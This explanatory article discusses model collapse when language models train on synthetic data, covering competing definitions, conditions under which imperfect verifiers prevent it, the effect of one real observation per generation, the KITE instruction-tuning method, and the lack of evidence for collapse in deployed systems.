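Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues define it as larger training sets no longer improving the model. The accumulation result also meets the second definition. After 100 generations, the training set is 100 times as large, but the error is 1.63 times the first generation's. With 100 times as much real data, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of the first generation's.

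*Context Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers use at least eight definitions of model collapse. According to *Position* (2025), an early version of the *Nature* paper defined early and late collapse, but its result about error growing without limit fits neither definition.

The proofs also assume different kinds of error. In the accumulation proof, each generation adds fresh random noise, which has less effect as the training set grows. In the strong-collapse proof, the synthetic data has a fixed mismatch with reality, which more data from the same source can't average out. For example, a generator might always give the wrong deadline for returns.

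Many developers also face a different choice from the one in the strong-collapse result, which compares a mixture with an equally large set of real data. If they have only n₁ real examples, they need to know whether adding synthetic ones helps. Comparing the formula with and without the synthetic data shows that it does when

p × c² < σ²d/n₁

The right-hand side is the error from training on the real data alone. Synthetic data therefore helps most when real data is scarce and the generator is accurate. A larger synthetic share requires a more accurate generator.

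Large-scale pretraining results are consistent with this. Kang and colleagues had success with mixtures of rewritten and natural web text, which they cite as evidence against extrapolating from collapse theory. However, synthetic textbooks often made their models worse. Rewritten pages may match the test text more closely than the textbooks do.

Training on synthetic data also doesn't necessarily create a loop. Alpaca, for example, was trained on output from text-davinci-003, which was never trained on Alpaca's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another and finds that collapse depends on contamination from unstable sources. A model can train on synthetic data alone without collapsing if its source is stable.

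### When an imperfect verifier is enough

None of these proofs includes a filter. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) show that filtering can change the outcome because a model may produce a good answer without ranking it first. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its first-choice answer was within 1% of the correct one in 20.2% of cases. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was that accurate in only 19.2%.

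Their theory covers questions with two possible answers. The generator gives the wrong one with probability p, and a verifier keeps a fraction φ of the correct answers and ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a student trained on what remains becomes perfectly accurate if

p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and learns exactly the wrong answers if p is above this limit. The condition is the same as (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means that correct answers must outnumber wrong ones after filtering. The verifier can therefore make many mistakes, as long as it keeps correct answers sufficiently more often than wrong ones.

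Take a generator that is wrong 70% of the time.

| Verifier | Highest tolerable error rate | Correct share of kept answers | Samples per kept answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 50% | 30% | 1 |
| Keeps 80% of correct and 30% of wrong answers | 73% | 53% | 2.2 |
| Keeps 20% of correct and 2% of wrong answers | 91% | 81% | 13.5 |

The last verifier rejects most of the correct answers but gives the cleanest data, and it requires six times as much generation as the second. Checking against known answers, as in the self-training methods described earlier, reduces ψ to zero, so any generator that is sometimes right can pass the test.

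Real tasks won't switch so sharply from success to failure. The theory also assumes that the questions come from the real distribution and only the answers are synthetic, so it doesn't cover the loss of rare questions. A verifier that checks correctness can't restore questions that are no longer generated.

A more capable model isn't always a better verifier. When Feng and colleagues used Llama 2 to write news summaries, training on the summaries Llama 3 selected gave worse results than training on those Llama 2 selected. The limit on p, estimated for each verifier, predicted the student's performance much better than the verifier's general ability did. A developer can estimate φ and ψ from a small set of checked answers before paying for a large dataset.

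### One real data point in every generation

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; final version in *Physical Review Letters*, May 2026) presents a mathematical result suggesting that very little outside data is needed. The paper studies exponential families, a class of statistical models that includes the bell curve and the toss of a biased coin.

For example, a model might estimate the probability that a coin lands heads, generate M tosses from that estimate, and set its new estimate to the share of heads among them. As this repeats, the estimate drifts randomly, with no bias up or down, until eventually all M tosses match. From then on, the model produces only heads or only tails.

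Now add one toss of the real coin in every generation. The model can no longer get stuck, because a real toss will eventually bring back the missing side. Jangjoo and colleagues derive how often the model takes each possible parameter value θ in the long run when m real observations arrive per generation:

probability of θ ∝ exp(−2m × KL divergence of the model from the real distribution)

Because M doesn't appear in this formula, one real observation per generation has the same long-run effect whether it is mixed with a thousand synthetic observations or a billion. The model just takes longer to reach that long-run state with a billion.

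A model that avoids collapse in this sense can still be inaccurate. For a fair coin and m = 1, every estimate between 0 and 1 is equally likely in the long run under the formula, so the model may give heads a probability of 5% in one period and 95% in another. With 100 real tosses per generation, the estimate typically stays within about 3.5 percentage points of 50%. A single real observation per generation helps even less with rare items. If that observation were a customer question, the cello question would come back only about once in a thousand generations.

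One outside data point does not always prevent collapse, although King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) claims that it does "in all cases". A model of coin tosses still ends up producing only heads if the outside data point is heads every time. Jangjoo and colleagues themselves write that the effect depends on the model and on the source of the outside data. Regularisation, which discourages extreme parameter values, can also prevent collapse without real data, but it failed in one of their examples.

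They also point out that large neural networks have far more parameters than the theory assumes. King's College London reports similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, but tests on larger networks are still to come.

### Instruction tuning over several generations

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) studied a process closer to current practice. A model writes new questions, a stronger outside model supplies checked answers, and the researchers train on all the data collected so far. They restart from the same base model each time, so errors can't build up in the parameters.

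An average score can hide opposite changes in individual skills. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on its accumulated synthetic data, it improved on school mathematics problems about money and data, where it was already strong, but got worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. One likely reason is that a model choosing its own questions mostly writes about what it already does well.

Their method, KITE, estimates the model's weak skills from its mistakes and prompts for questions about them. It makes less probable words more likely during generation, then samples several answers to each question and measures how much their meanings differ. If the answers all agree, the question is probably too easy, or the model is confidently wrong. If they differ widely, the question may be too hard. KITE keeps questions between these extremes, so it generates several answers even for questions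 it discards.

The table shows average accuracy over four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training data | Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 71.1% | 59.5% |
| Self-Instruct | 71.5% | 60.0% |
| Human data | 71.9% | 60.7% |
| KITE | 72.9% | 61.5% |

KITE beat the best competing method by 0.9 points on the larger model and 0.6 on the smaller one. However, the competing methods also improved on the initial models' averages, so these results are stronger evidence that KITE chooses questions better than that it prevents collapse. The same outside model checked the answers for every method, and this may have protected against collapse more than the choice of questions did.

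### Collapse in deployed models

None of these experiments shows model collapse in a deployed system. The language models in the *Nature* and accumulation experiments had at most 125 million parameters. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* says that collapse has not happened in an actively deployed system, but cites no systematic search for it.

Live Science also suggests that bland or inaccurate answers could be signs of minor collapse. Such answers are weak evidence, because Olmo 3's answers became more uniform through ordinary post-training, and models invented facts long before synthetic data was common. To show early collapse, researchers would have to test successive models on rare content and trace any losses to text from earlier models. Outsiders can rarely do this, because most developers of deployed models don't publish their training data.
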